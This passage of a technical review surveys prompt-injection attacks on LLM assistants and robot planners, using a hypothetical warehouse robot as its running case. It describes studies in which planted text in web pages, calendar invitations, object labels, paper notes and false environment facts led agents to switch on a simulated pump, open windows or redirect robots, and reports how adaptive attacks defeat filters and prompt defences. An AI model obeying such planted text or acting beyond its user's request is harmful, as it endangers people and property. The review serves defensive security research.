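The overall figure therefore depends heavily on three small open models, which average 86%, while GPT-4o and Claude average 33%. The paper also describes its design inconsistently. The Claude model is 4.6 in the list of models but 5 in the results, and the design as described, with three versions of each attack, would produce 4,500 trials.

False values were the most effective attack in every task. They succeeded in 97% of trials on maintenance work orders, in all of GPT-4o's trials and in 45% of Claude's, although Claude resisted nearly all other attacks. Watson and colleagues suggest that a request to correct a value looks like ordinary work, so it raises less suspicion than a request to ignore instructions. R7's assistant is in a similar position because changes to a speed or a bay are routine.

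The scoring searches for telltale text, so it cannot easily separate a model that obeyed an attack from one that quoted the attack in order to report it. In one output, Claude reported that a document contained a planted price and used the real one instead. In another, it flagged a confidential reference number as suspicious but printed the number in the warning. Some of the outputs counted in Claude's 10.7% may therefore be warnings, although a warning that prints a confidential number still leaks it.

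A false work order could still harm someone, for example if a technician reads in it that a damaged wheel has passed inspection. An authorization gate would not catch this, because the operator would have approved the job, based on a false report. Watson and colleagues recommend comparing several sources. For R7, that could mean checking the work order against the technician's own inspection record before anyone releases the robot.

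### A simulated pump

An informal blog experiment went further by giving the assistant a tool for controlling equipment. In *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, the blogger veganmosfet connected a small home-made agent to a mock SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) server. Operators use SCADA software to monitor and control industrial equipment such as pumps. The mock server held a few values, including a pump's on/off state, its flow and a tank level, but was not connected to real equipment.

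The agent could fetch web pages, read files, and list, read or set the values on the server. Its standing instructions were to prefer safe, read-only commands unless the user explicitly asked for something else, and the description of the tool for setting values included a warning that the tool controlled real industrial equipment. The agent's software had no permission checks of its own.

The user asked the agent to fetch or summarise a web page that contained invisible planted text. After fetching the page, the agent used its tool for setting values to switch on the simulated pump, which the user had not mentioned. This happened with all six models in the experiment, from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model running on a local computer to the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The same planted text worked on the four open models, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 each needed their own, and GPT-5 took more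 effort.

The blogger adjusted the text until each attack worked once and ran no repeated trials, so the results don't show how often a given text would succeed. The post implies that a reliable attack on GPT-5 would have taken more time. The experiment shows that a warning in a tool's description is weak protection, because the warning is just more text in the model's input. Tool calls went to the pump with no software in between, so any altered call was bound to succeed.

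When the blogger asked the models afterwards why they had not sought permission, their replies contained apologies, and GPT-5's included a promise not to do it again without clear permission. Such promises have no effect on the next session unless somebody changes the agent. The blogger's remedy was to remove every tool that can write to the SCADA system and disable writing in the system itself. For R7, this would mean an assistant that can report the robot's position but cannot move it.

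### Calendar invitations that opened a window

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, made a commercial assistant operate real devices in a home. They demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against assistants based on Google's Gemini. Three of these used Google Home, through which the assistant could control lights, a boiler and motorised windows.

The attacker sent a calendar invitation with planted text in its title. This required knowing the victim's email address, and the victim's calendar had to be set to add the invitation. Google offers stricter settings that exclude invitations from unknown senders, though a colleague or former friend might already count as known. The victim then asked Gemini about upcoming events and thanked it for the answer. Gemini responded to the thanks by opening a window, switching on the boiler or turning on the lights. The team tested the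 attack on their own accounts and in their own homes, and recorded the results on video.

Google had already split the assistant into agents with private contexts. One read the calendar, another controlled the home, and only a central model could start either of them. But the calendar agent had to send the central model a report, which included the invitation's title. The central model could then call the home agent with permissions that the calendar agent did not have. Separating R7's ticket reader from its fleet manager would leave the same weakness if one model received the ticket text and could also start jobs.

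The attacker also needed no knowledge of the window's motor. Google Home translated an ordinary phrase into a device command, much as R7's fleet manager turns a destination into a route. The demonstration is therefore more relevant to operator assistants than the difference between a window and a robot might suggest. However, it involved only a simple command to a fixed device. A mobile robot also has navigation software and speed limits, and the home demonstration does not show how these would affect an injected command.

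Nassi and colleagues did not report success rates. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which analyses a version of the attack that streams video of the victim, notes that a calendar question does not always trigger it. The team did calculate a "likelihood" score from six factors, each rated from 0 to 3. The home attacks needed a standard laptop (3), a computer science graduate's skill (2), no special timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day of preparation (3) and a common action by the user (2):

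(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

A score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely" on their scale, though the score measures how easy an attack is, not how often anyone attempts one. Opening a window was rated a critical risk because someone could then photograph the victim at home. The boiler and lights were rated high.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to deal with them. By late June, Google said it had introduced user confirmation for more actions, including device control, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers that look for planted instructions. It said it had also rerun the original attacks and variations on them in internal tests. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks.

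Nassi and colleagues also estimated the effect of the defences they proposed. They assumed that an attacker facing these defences would need expert skills, costly computers, inside knowledge and months of preparation. These assumptions lower the score to 7/6, or about 1.2, which they class as "unlikely". The lower score is a forecast, because nobody tested the assumptions by attacking the defended system.

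### Missing checks in the software around the model

Google's user confirmations only work if the assistant's software requests them before the action and cannot skip them. This software, often called the runtime, builds prompts, reads the model's output, carries out tool calls and checks permissions. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the runtime of OpenClaw, an open-source, non-robotic agent that runs on a person's own computer and can use its files, browser and stored passwords.

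The team collected 602 security advisories the project published between late January and mid-May 2026 and recovered the faulty code for 446 of them. The largest class, with 77 advisories, was authorization bypass, in which a caller can get around an existing check. Another 18 were classed as missing authorization, and 10 as missing authentication, where the software does not establish who is calling. Of the 446, 12 were critical and 134 were high severity.

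Some of these faults create another route for planted text. One advisory describes how OpenClaw copied the name of a working folder into the model's standing instructions, so anyone who could name the folder could add text to those instructions. A robot's job names and map labels could cause the same problem if an integrator put them in the prompt without checking them. If a permission check ran after the tool call had taken effect, the log would show a correct refusal even though R7 was already moving.

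Zhang and colleagues wrote rules for two code-scanning programs to find such faults automatically. On 217 advisories set aside for testing, the rules raised the share detected from 21.7% to 66.8% with one program and from 13.8% to 75.1% with the other. This measure is generous because any warning in a file that the developers later repaired counted as a detection. On OpenClaw's current code, each program produced more than 3,400 warnings with the rules. A reviewer checked 50 of them and judged six to be real matches.

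The programs had particular trouble with faults that depend on what the software is supposed to allow. A scanner can detect that a function checks for permission, but the code doesn't show whether the check enforces the right policy. For R7, the correct policy is in the operator's approval, so a scanner would need a machine-readable copy of that approval to check whether the code enforces the policy.

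The audit shows that a company cannot assume a permission check works just because it appears on the architecture diagram. The number of advisories does not show that OpenClaw is less secure than other agents, because its code is public and the project publishes its faults. A commercial operator assistant with the same faults might have no public list of them.

### Attacks on working robots

Researchers staged all the attacks described above, and none moved an industrial or mobile robot. Laboratory studies have tested planted text on robot planners, but they cannot show whether criminals, competitors or disgruntled contractors have tried this at a working site.

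Nassi and colleagues list the small number of attacks seen outside research among the reasons why industry rates the risk as low. For robots, a lack of public reports would be weak evidence of safety, partly because few sites are likely to run an assistant that both reads outsiders' text and can start motion. Suppose there were 20 such sites, that each had probability p of suffering an attack during a year, and that every attack became public. The chance of hearing about none would be

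(1 − p)²⁰

If 20 sites each had an independent probability p of being attacked in a year, and every attack became public, the probability of a year without reports would be (1 − p)²⁰. This is still 5% when p is about 14%, so a year without reports could not rule out a rate that most warehouse managers would find alarming. If only one attack in four became public, that probability would be (1 − p/4)²⁰, and p could be as high as 56%. The number of sites and the reporting rate are invented, but the calculation shows that a lack of reports is weak evidence that attacks are rare when there are few sites and many attacks go unreported.

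Attacks of this kind are probably underreported. A supervisor who finds a tote in the wrong bay will probably suspect a typing mistake, and by then someone may have edited or deleted the ticket containing the planted text. Even a company that finds the text may prefer to remove it, block the vendor's account and say nothing publicly, especially if nobody was hurt.

A site could learn more from its records if they linked each movement to an approval and to the text in the prompt. R7's records lack these links. With them, an investigator could search for movements without an approval and read the text in the prompt just before each one. Without them, a site might not know it had been attacked and honestly report that it had not.

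## Experiments that inject text into robot planners

A planner is the language model, or the component built on one, that turns a goal into a sequence of robot actions. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups gave robot planners text that an attacker might write, then recorded which actions followed. Most of the groups worked in simulation.

For R7, these experiments are evidence about the probability that the assistant alters its tool call once planted text has reached the model. Researchers usually report this as an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's intended outcome occurs. Teams count different outcomes as success, such as a changed plan, a movement, or a partly completed list of harmful actions, so a 60% rate in one study may not be comparable to a 60% rate in another.

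### A robot that takes orders from labels

*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) used a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, running ROS 2. Character-recognition software reads the text on an object in front of the robot's camera, and a ROS 2 node passes the text to a language model. The model answers with an action label such as "move to zone A", which ordinary code converts into a velocity command.

In a normal run, the object's label told the robot to go to zone A, and all five models sent it there every time. In an attack run, the label also contained text meant to send the robot to zone B. Dorzhiev tried three classes of such text:

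- a direct override, which openly tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions
- a false system message, which starts on a new line as though the robot's own software had written it
- a template imitation, which surrounds the order with markers like those that separate instructions from other text in a prompt

Each class had one fixed wording, which Dorzhiev ran 100 times on each model. An attack succeeded if the robot moved towards zone B. If no velocity command arrived in time, the run counted as a failure. The table gives the success rates measured without the filter that Dorzhiev also built.

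| Model | Parameters | Direct override | False system message | Template imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-Turbo | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct-Lite | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | about 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

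The table's average of 83.5% is a poor guide to any single model. Llama-3-8B and Qwen ignored the direct override in all 100 runs and followed the other two classes in all 100. An integrator who tested either model only with direct overrides would have concluded that it was immune. Dorzhiev suggests that these models learned in training to resist the typical vocabulary of an override, but did not test this.

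Size did not predict resistance either, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama and the much smaller Gemma both failed every time. This shows that a large model can be vulnerable, but with only one model of each size, all from different families, it can't establish how size affects vulnerability in general.

Dorzhiev also turned the attacks into synthetic speech, transcribed them with the speech-recognition model Whisper, and gave each transcript to DeepSeek 30 times. Whisper garbled the template markers almost completely, yet the robot still went to zone B in 29 of 30 runs, and the other run timed out. DeepSeek evidently didn't need the markers to act on the order. In other trials, Dorzhiev falsified readings from the robot's LiDAR, a laser distance sensor, but this assumes access to the robot's internal messages, which would also let the attacker send velocity commands directly.

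The high rates probably owe a lot to where the text arrived. This robot got its orders only from the label, so the genuine order and the planted one came through the same channel, and the model couldn't use the channel to determine which had authority. R7's assistant gets the job from the operator and reads the ticket separately. The vendor would have to type in the operator's chat box to recreate Dorzhiev's conditions.

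### Five runs or a hundred

With five runs per cell, all of Dorzhiev's results were either 0% or 100%. DeepSeek's rate for template imitation was 100% in five runs but 61% after 100 runs, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the data) of 51 to 71%.

Small samples do this easily. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that all n runs succeed is pⁿ. For a true rate of 61% and five runs,

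0.61⁵ ≈ 0.08

so about one five-run test in twelve would report a perfect score. The same formula gives the lowest true rate that is still plausible after a perfect score. Setting pⁿ equal to 0.025, the usual cut-off for a 95% interval, gives

p = 0.025^(1/n)

which is 48% for five runs and 96% for 100. Zeros work the same way. After five failed attacks out of five, the true rate could still be as high as 52%, and after 100 failures out of 100 it could be 3.6%. Even 3.6% might matter at a warehouse, because an attacker who could file 20 tickets would then have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

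In 15 of the 100 runs behind the 61% figure, the service that hosts DeepSeek answered too late, and these runs counted as failed attacks. Of the 85 runs answered in time, 61 (72%) sent the robot to zone B. The 61% rate describes the attack on this robot with this service, but the 72% rate is fairer for comparing models.

Dorzhiev sensibly recommends at least 100 runs, but these would only measure how consistently one wording works. Each model always picked its most probable next token, so the same text should produce nearly the same output each time, and Dorzhiev attributes the variation in this cell to the hosting service. An attacker needs only one wording that works, and repeating the same text doesn't show how many other wordings would.

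### Separating the order from the planted text

*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested whether a separate channel for orders helps against an attacker who plays short, false safety warnings near a household robot to make it stop. Four vision-language models, which accept both images and text, received a generated picture of a room, the operator's order and a transcript of the warning, then chose an action. The experiment ended with that choice and sent no motor commands.

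When the operator's order and the warning both arrived as transcribed speech, the warning stopped the robot in 6.7 to 12.2% of trials, depending on the model. Sending the order through a separate text channel cut the rate by a factor of two to four, to between 2.2 and 3.9%. All these rates are low partly because they combine results for weak and strong phrases and include prompts written to resist the attack.

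In another arrangement, both messages were spoken, but the prompt marked the operator's voice as verified and the other speaker as unknown. InternVL's rate fell from 11.8% to 4.9%, but the rates for Gemini and Qwen rose by about two percentage points, so a label inside the prompt cannot replace a provenance label.

*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, August 2026) made a similar comparison, with harmful actions as the attacker's goal. Nagaraja and Bahsi had also worked on the threat model with six crossings. The study used LLaMAR, a research system that plans for one or more robots, in a simulated kitchen with GPT-4o-mini as the model. The robot's tasks were to put food or tableware in the fridge or to slice food. The attacker wanted it to break a mug and an egg or, in a harder version, to put a knife in the microwave, which takes four actions in the right order.

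The team added the planted text either to the task description or to the list of the robot's observations. Text in the observations leaves the operator's order unchanged, as a poisoned ticket would. LLaMAR cannot read writing in camera images, so the team put the text straight into the list. They call their rates an upper bound because a real robot would misread some signs. Misreading would not lower the rates for R7, whose assistant receives tickets as clean text. A more skilful attacker might also achieve higher rates.

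Success here means the share of the attacker's actions that the simulator confirmed. If the robot broke the mug but not the egg, the run scored 50%. Each cell in the table shows the average of five runs for this two-action goal during the first fridge job.

| Class of planted text | In the observations | In the task description |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 20% | 50% |
| False system override | 50% | 50% |
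| False safety notice | 70% | 60% |
| False fault report that redirects the job | 20% | 0% |
| Order in the robot's command format | 70% | 60% |

Keeping the order separate may have helped against the plain instruction, although five runs are too few to be sure. It made little difference against the override, the safety notice or the formatted order. In nine of the ten runs with the false fault report, the robot completed neither its own job nor the attacker's.

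For the knife and microwave, the average over three classes was 15% when the text was in the observations and 45% when it was in the task description. Nagaraja and colleagues say this is because the task description reaches the module that divides a job into steps, whereas observations reach only the module that picks the next action. That explanation is doubtful, because elsewhere in the paper they describe the first module acting on injected observations. The 15% figure is little reassurance about R7, because changing a bay takes only one altered value, while the knife and microwave attack takes four coordinated actions.

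In 10 of the 80 runs on this job, the robot finished its work and also did everything the attacker wanted. A supervisor who checked only the fridge would have found nothing wrong. In another 44 runs, the attacker succeeded and the robot failed its job. The attack did not cause all of those failures, since the robot also failed the job in three of ten runs without planted text.

### From one robot to another

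LLaMAR can control several robots with a single request to the model. The prompt contains every robot's observations, and the model returns one action for each robot. Nagaraja and colleagues put a false safety notice in the observations of one robot, Alice, but not in those of its teammate, Bob. Bob carried out at least one of the attacker's actions in all five runs. When they put the notice in Bob's observations instead, Alice did nothing harmful in any of five runs.

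When the team later repeated the first condition, Bob was affected in three of five runs (60%), compared with 100% the first time. One should expect about this much variation from samples of this size.

They attribute the one-way effect to Alice coming first in the prompt, so that the model has already chosen Alice's action when it reaches Bob's observations. This explanation does not fit a single request, because a model processes the whole prompt before it produces any output. Perhaps the model tends to give extra jobs to robots listed later. Consistent with this, Bob averaged 7.2 harmful actions and Alice 2.4 when both robots' observations contained the notice.

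The team then gave each robot its own request to the model, with only its own observations. The notice affected Bob in none of five runs, compared with three of five before. If the change had no effect, the chance that all three affected runs would fall in the original group is 1 in 12, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. A test with three robots and separate requests also found no spread in five runs. An effect is plausible because the notice no longer appeared among Bob's observations. However, the robots still shared a memory, so the separation was incomplete. A more elaborate text entered that memory through Alice and led Bob to break the egg in one of five runs, after Bob had finished its own job.

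A fleet assistant has a similar structure when one model can dispatch many robots. A poisoned ticket about R7 could send a different robot to Bay 5, and an investigator who looked only at the second robot's tickets would find no planted text.

### False facts in place of orders

Planted text can mislead a planner through false facts, without giving an order. Many planners receive a written description of the robot's surroundings that lists the objects present, their positions and uses, the rules for the current stage of the job, and the result of the last action. In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed a few of these entries so that they falsely supported the attacker's plan. They left the user's order, the model and the robot's software unchanged. For R7, the equivalent would be a record that falsely lists Bay 3 as closed and Bay 5 as its replacement.

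The team tested three models in three simulated environments: household activities in VirtualHome, arm movements in RLBench, and indoor tasks in AI2-THOR, the simulator that Nagaraja and colleagues also used. They measured success twice. The planning rate is the share of trials in which the plan matched the attacker's goal, and the execution rate is the share in which the simulated world ended up as the attacker wanted. Both rates count only tasks that the model had completed correctly without an attack. The published percentages fit 150 trials for each model in each environment, of which between 38 and 105 qualified. These are averages over the three environments:

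| Model | Planning rate | Execution rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.1% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 79.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 97.0% | 47.8% |

Roughly half of the altered plans failed in the simulator, for example because an object was out of reach or the plan left out a necessary step. Counting altered plans alone would therefore have overstated the physical effect by about a factor of two. But the failure rate depends on how hard the attacker's goal is to carry out. Nagaraja and colleagues found that nearly every harmful action the model attempted also succeeded. A transport job to Bay 5 is easier to carry out than most kitchen work, because the fleet manager needs only a valid bay and a free robot.

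Liu and colleagues also planted ordinary orders at the same point in the prompt. In AI2-THOR, these orders changed 5.8% of Qwen's plans and 6.7% of GPT-5.6-luna's, while false facts changed 100% and 47.6% of their plans, respectively. A model that resists most planted orders can therefore still act on false facts. Watson and colleagues similarly found that false values were the most effective attack in factory documents.

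To reach the 100% figure, an attacker must be able to alter suitable fields and keep the entries consistent. DeepSeek's planning rate in AI2-THOR dropped from 100% to 12.5% when the team put false information in unsuitable fields, and to 37.5% when the altered entries contradicted one another. Liu and colleagues assume the attacker has access to the description but do not specify how. R7's vendor can't edit the robot's position or the warehouse map, but a vendor would naturally report a fault or restriction in a ticket, so a false one there might look ordinary.

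The team tried one attack on a physical humanoid robot, which was told to walk a set route once and return to the start. The planner had no camera input, so the researchers wrote the description of the room by hand for both the normal walk and the attack. With the altered description, the robot left the route partway and walked towards a computer. The researchers report no success rate. The demonstration shows that false text in the prompt can change a real robot's path, but it does not show how an attacker would put the text there.

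### Signs and notes in front of a camera

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, used an automated search to choose the words and colours of signs for cameras to read. They tried the signs on a small robotic car with another vehicle in its path, so the right decision was to stop. Given photographs from the car's camera, GPT-4o chose to proceed in 4.3% of trials with no sign, 87.8% with a sign on the other vehicle and 92.5% with a sign at the side. The rates for the open model InternVL were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, the signs also overrode the car's navigation when the team placed them in its surroundings. In a flight simulator, a drone that had always landed on the safer of two roofs landed on the other in 92% of runs once a sign was there.

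*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, August 2026) tests an attack closer to R7's case, because the operator's command came separately as text. A robot arm's planner had to put fruit in the blue basket while a printed note lay on the table. The team ran 5,670 trials on photographs of a real workspace, and no arm moved. An attack succeeded if the planner chose the item and basket that the attacker intended. This happened in 27.0% of attack trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes that looked like generic basket labels never worked, while notes attributed to the system, an operator or a safety authority worked in 57 to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command.

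In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the planner's written explanation mentioned the note, so the models had read it and given it priority over the command. A more detailed command did not prevent the attacks, which succeeded against Gemini 21.3% of the time when the operator named only the basket and 41.2% when the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule, apparently because the note could then be mistaken for a change to that rule. A precise order from R7's operator may therefore offer little protection unless an authorization gate enforces it.

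### The studies side by side

| Study | Entry channel | Simulation or hardware | Models | Trials | Motor command issued? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorzhiev | Object labels that also carry the robot's task | Simulated wheeled robot | Five, from about 4 to 284 billion parameters | 1,500 attack runs in the main test, 100 per cell | Yes, to a simulated robot |
| Steinberg and Gal | Transcribed speech, with the order in the same channel or a separate one | Generated images, no robot | Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B, Qwen3-VL-32B | 20 repetitions per single-phrase condition | No |
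| Nagaraja and colleagues | Task description or observations | Simulated kitchen | GPT-4o-mini | 252 runs, mostly 5 per cell | Simulated actions only |
| Liu and colleagues | Written description of the surroundings | Three simulators and one humanoid robot | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.6-luna, Qwen-3.6-Plus | 38 to 105 qualifying trials per cell; one robot demonstration | Simulated actions; the humanoid walked |
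| Burbano and colleagues | Signs in view of a camera | Images, a flight simulator and a small robotic car | GPT-4o, InternVL | Image sets, repeated simulated flights and photographs from the car | Yes, to a simulated drone; the university also reports an effect on the car's navigation |
| Samarakoon and colleagues | Paper notes beside a separate text command | Photographs of a real workspace | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-VL-32B | 5,670, including controls | No |

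### What carries over to an assistant that reads tickets

None of these six studies directly tests an assistant like R7's, which retrieves outsiders' documents and can also start a job. The closest are the kitchen trials that planted text in the observations and the trials that planted it on paper notes. In both, the command was separate from the planted text, and the attacks still often worked.

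That much probably carries over to operator assistants, which also put the order and the outside text into one prompt. The difference between models should carry over too. The same note worked on GPT-4o and failed on Qwen, and a model could be unaffected by one class of text and highly vulnerable to another. A company would have to test the model it uses with both false facts and planted orders, and test again when the supplier changes the model.

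The percentages do not carry over to an assistant that reads tickets. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may resist planted orders better, although Liu and colleagues' results suggest less progress against false facts. The planted text was also short and prominent, whereas a ticket may contain pages of correspondence. That length might make an attack less effective, as large programs did in the GitHub Copilot tests. However, an assistant might be more susceptible because its job is to take tickets seriously, while a fruit-sorting robot has no particular reason to follow instructions on a piece of paper.

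Because the rate is so uncertain, a designer may prefer not to depend on it. Chepuri and Srivastava cite RIPA and the false-warning attacks as grounds for assuming that an attacker may fully control the planner and everything it reads.

A direct test would need no new technology. A team could connect an assistant to a simulated R7, give it the operator's order for tote 14, and let it retrieve tickets from a realistic queue. Some tickets would be clean and others would contain planted orders or false facts, preferably in 100 different wordings. The team would record every change of bay or speed in the tool call, and whether a velocity command followed. The queue should also include genuine restrictions, such as a lower speed limit for the new wheel, because otherwise an assistant that ignored every ticket would get a perfect score.

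## Tests of filters, prompts and model training

Most of the planners in these experiments had no defence beyond what their developers had trained into the model. A company that connects an assistant to R7 could reduce the number of planted tickets that lead to an altered tool call by marking untrusted passages in the prompt, screening text before the model reads it, or choosing a model trained to rank sources of instructions. All three can work well against attacks the defender already knows, but the published results are much worse against attackers who adjust their text to the defence.

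### How the defences work

R7's software marks the vendor's message by putting special delimiters around it, and the standing instructions tell the model to treat anything between them as information only. A variant repeats the operator's request after the ticket, so that the real job comes last in the prompt. Marking takes little effort and can be used with any model. But the delimiters, like the role labels in ROSA's prompt, are only more tokens, so they help only if the model treats them as intended.

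An input filter checks the ticket before it enters the prompt. Some filters use rules to detect suspicious wording or formatting. Others use a second model, usually a small one trained on examples of harmless and planted text, to score each passage, and they block anything that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more ordinary tickets.

Developers can train the model on examples in which a document or tool result contains an instruction that conflicts with the user's, and reward it for continuing the user's task. The training follows a ranking, called an instruction hierarchy, which usually puts the developer's standing instructions first, then the user's requests, then retrieved text. The ranking does not help against false information, such as an untrue report that Bay 3 is closed, because the report contains no instruction to rank lower.

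### A warning in the robot's prompt

Zhang, Dewitt and colleagues (2024) at the University of Western Australia ran an early test of a prompt defence on a robot, in simulation, for *A Study on Prompt Injection Attack Against LLM-Integrated Mobile Robotic Systems*. They had GPT-4o steer a wheeled robot towards a red can, using a camera image, a LiDAR picture and typed instructions, and replaced between 30% and 100% of the typed instructions with attacks. Overt attacks asked for plainly harmful actions, while goal-hijacking attacks sounded reasonable but worked against the task. This was direct injection, because the attacker typed in the operator's place.

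The defence was a warning in the prompt that the human instruction might come from an attacker. The model also had to state, for each input, whether it was an attack. The team reports an overall improvement of 30.8%, which is easy to mistake for a fall in attack success. It is an average of relative changes in six measures:

detection = (51.9 + 28.1 + 31.4) / 3 = 37.1%

performance = (99.9 − 2.9 − 23.9) / 3 = 24.4%

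overall = (37.1 + 24.4) / 2 ≈ 30.8%

The detection terms are precision (the share of alarms that were real attacks), recall (the share of attacks that raised an alarm) and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and so counts them again. The performance terms are a mission score and two deductions, one for the increase in text processed and one for the increase in response time. None of these six terms measures how often the attacker got the intended result.

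In *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (2025), Zhang, Kong and colleagues extended their earlier work by combining the warning with a memory of the robot's last commands and their results, and with a rule that rejects moves ending too close to an obstacle. Precision was above 0.9, so most alarms were correct. Recall was only 0.30 for overt attacks and 0.32 for goal hijacking, so the model missed about two attacks in three.

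These averages also cast doubt on the 30.8%. Without the defence, GPT-4o detected no goal-hijacking attacks, so calculating a relative improvement for them would mean dividing by zero. The published recall figure of 28.1% is close to the average of the relative rise for overt attacks (23%) and the absolute rise for goal hijacking (32 percentage points). If the team calculated it that way, the headline number mixes relative and absolute changes.

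The mission score gives partial credit to failed trials. A trial scores 1 if the robot reaches the target, 0.6 × s/S if time runs out, and 0.3 × s/S if something such as a crash interrupts it, where s is the number of steps taken and S the maximum. A robot that never reaches the target can therefore score as much as 0.6. Under overt attacks, the framework raised the average score from 0.22 to 0.50, about the level without any attack, but an average of 0.50 doesn't mean half the missions succeeded. Under goal hijacking, the score rose from 0.13 to 0.23.

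On a physical Pioneer robot in one fixed laboratory layout, the scores rose from 0.36 to 0.50 under overt attacks and from 0.25 to 0.32 under goal hijacking. These results are useful, but it is unclear which part of the framework produced them. The 2024 robot had the memory and the movement rule before the team added the warning. The 2025 paper repeats the 30.8% figure but describes an undefended robot that had neither.

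Zhang and colleagues also report a 325% improvement in simulated rooms with different obstacles, where half the instructions were overt attacks. The undefended robot scored zero on several measures in these rooms, and percentage gains over a near-zero baseline can be very large. The detection rates are more informative. They rose from 19% without the framework to 53% with it in an empty room, and from 2% to 44% among moving obstacles.

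### RIPA's two-stage filter

Dorzhiev tested a filter on the simulated robot that takes orders from labels. The filter first applies rules that check each message for suspicious words and formatting, and immediately blocks any message that names both zone A and zone B. Other messages that the rules flag go to a small Llama model, which classifies them as safe or malicious. If the model returns an error, the filter blocks the message. Messages that the rules don't flag go straight to the planner.

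The filter stopped every attack in the three classes that had mostly succeeded without it. Its rules already covered those patterns, so this result mainly confirms that the code worked. Dorzhiev then wrote 19 altered texts and ran each one 30 times.

| Outcome | Number of texts |
|---|---|
| The rule about naming both zones blocked it | 9 |
| The second-stage model judged it malicious | 5 |
| It passed the filter, but the planner kept to zone A | 3 |
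| It passed the filter, and the robot went to zone B | 2 |

In 58 of the 570 runs (10.2%), the text passed the filter and the robot went to zone B. Two texts accounted for all of these, one succeeding in 30 of its 30 runs and the other in 28 of 30. The 10.2% therefore depends on which texts Dorzhiev selected, since an attacker who found either of these two would succeed nearly every time. The filter missed 5 of the 19 texts, including three that the planner did not follow.

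The second-stage model never received those five, because the rules had classed them all as clean. It rejected every text it received, but it received only texts that the rules had flagged. A better second model would therefore have made no difference here. Sending it every message might help, but would require an extra model call each time and probably cause more false alarms.

Dorzhiev had earlier measured a rate of 52.6% with a simplified version of the rules, and corrected the figure after testing the filter the robot used. Much of the improvement came from the rule about naming both zones, which stopped nine of the 14 blocked texts.

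The filter inspected only text from labels and speech. It did not check false LiDAR readings, which entered the model's standing instructions by another route. R7's assistant has several such routes, including robot logs and notes saved from earlier sessions, and a filter on the ticket queue would not check them.

### False alarms on ordinary tickets

The same rule against naming two places would make the filter hard to use in R7's warehouse. It would block the operator's approved order, which names both Dock A and Bay 3, and almost any other transport order. It would also block a repair ticket that named the bay where the wheel failed and the one where the technician tested it.

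Dorzhiev tested 20 harmless messages and found no false alarms, but each was a simple order that named one zone, so none triggered the rule that did most of the blocking. For harmless messages that name both zones, the false-alarm rate is 100% by design. Even for simple orders like those tested, zero false alarms in 20 messages is consistent with a true rate as high as about 14% (a one-sided 95% bound, as in the earlier example of 20 sites without a reported attack). At that rate, a warehouse with 50 tickets a day would have seven held up.

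Manuals would be even harder for a filter to classify, because they consist largely of instructions. It may flag a page that tells a technician to ignore a warning light during a reset, or to override a brake before moving the robot by hand, because such text closely resembles an attack. A fair test would run several hundred real tickets and manual pages through the filter. If 300 of them produced no false alarms, the 95% upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate would be about 1%.

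Even a 1% false-alarm rate may be too high. If one ticket in 10,000 contains planted text and the filter catches it, the filter would also flag about 100 harmless tickets. A reviewer might reasonably begin to release flagged tickets without reading them closely.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Dorzhiev's 19 texts were a fixed set, but a determined attacker would revise a text after seeing what happened. Researchers call a test with such an attacker adaptive. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), adaptive attacks broke all eight defences covered.

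*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using automated searches and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own tests, but in this study attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time.

| Defence | Method | Success of known attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
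|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Marking passages; repeating the user's request | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filtering | Not given | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filtering | Not given | 71% |

On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every case. Combining several filters did not solve the problem either. Many successful texts were not obviously harmful, so a filter could catch them only by also blocking more harmless text.

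How much of this applies to R7's vendor is debatable. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power, and when testing filters they also gave the automated search the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A vendor who files tickets gets no comparable feedback and may not even learn whether R7 moved. But a vendor who knows which model and filter the warehouse uses may be able to obtain both and practise in private. The tests measured whether a defence can withstand a capable attacker, so they provide little evidence of how common such attackers are.

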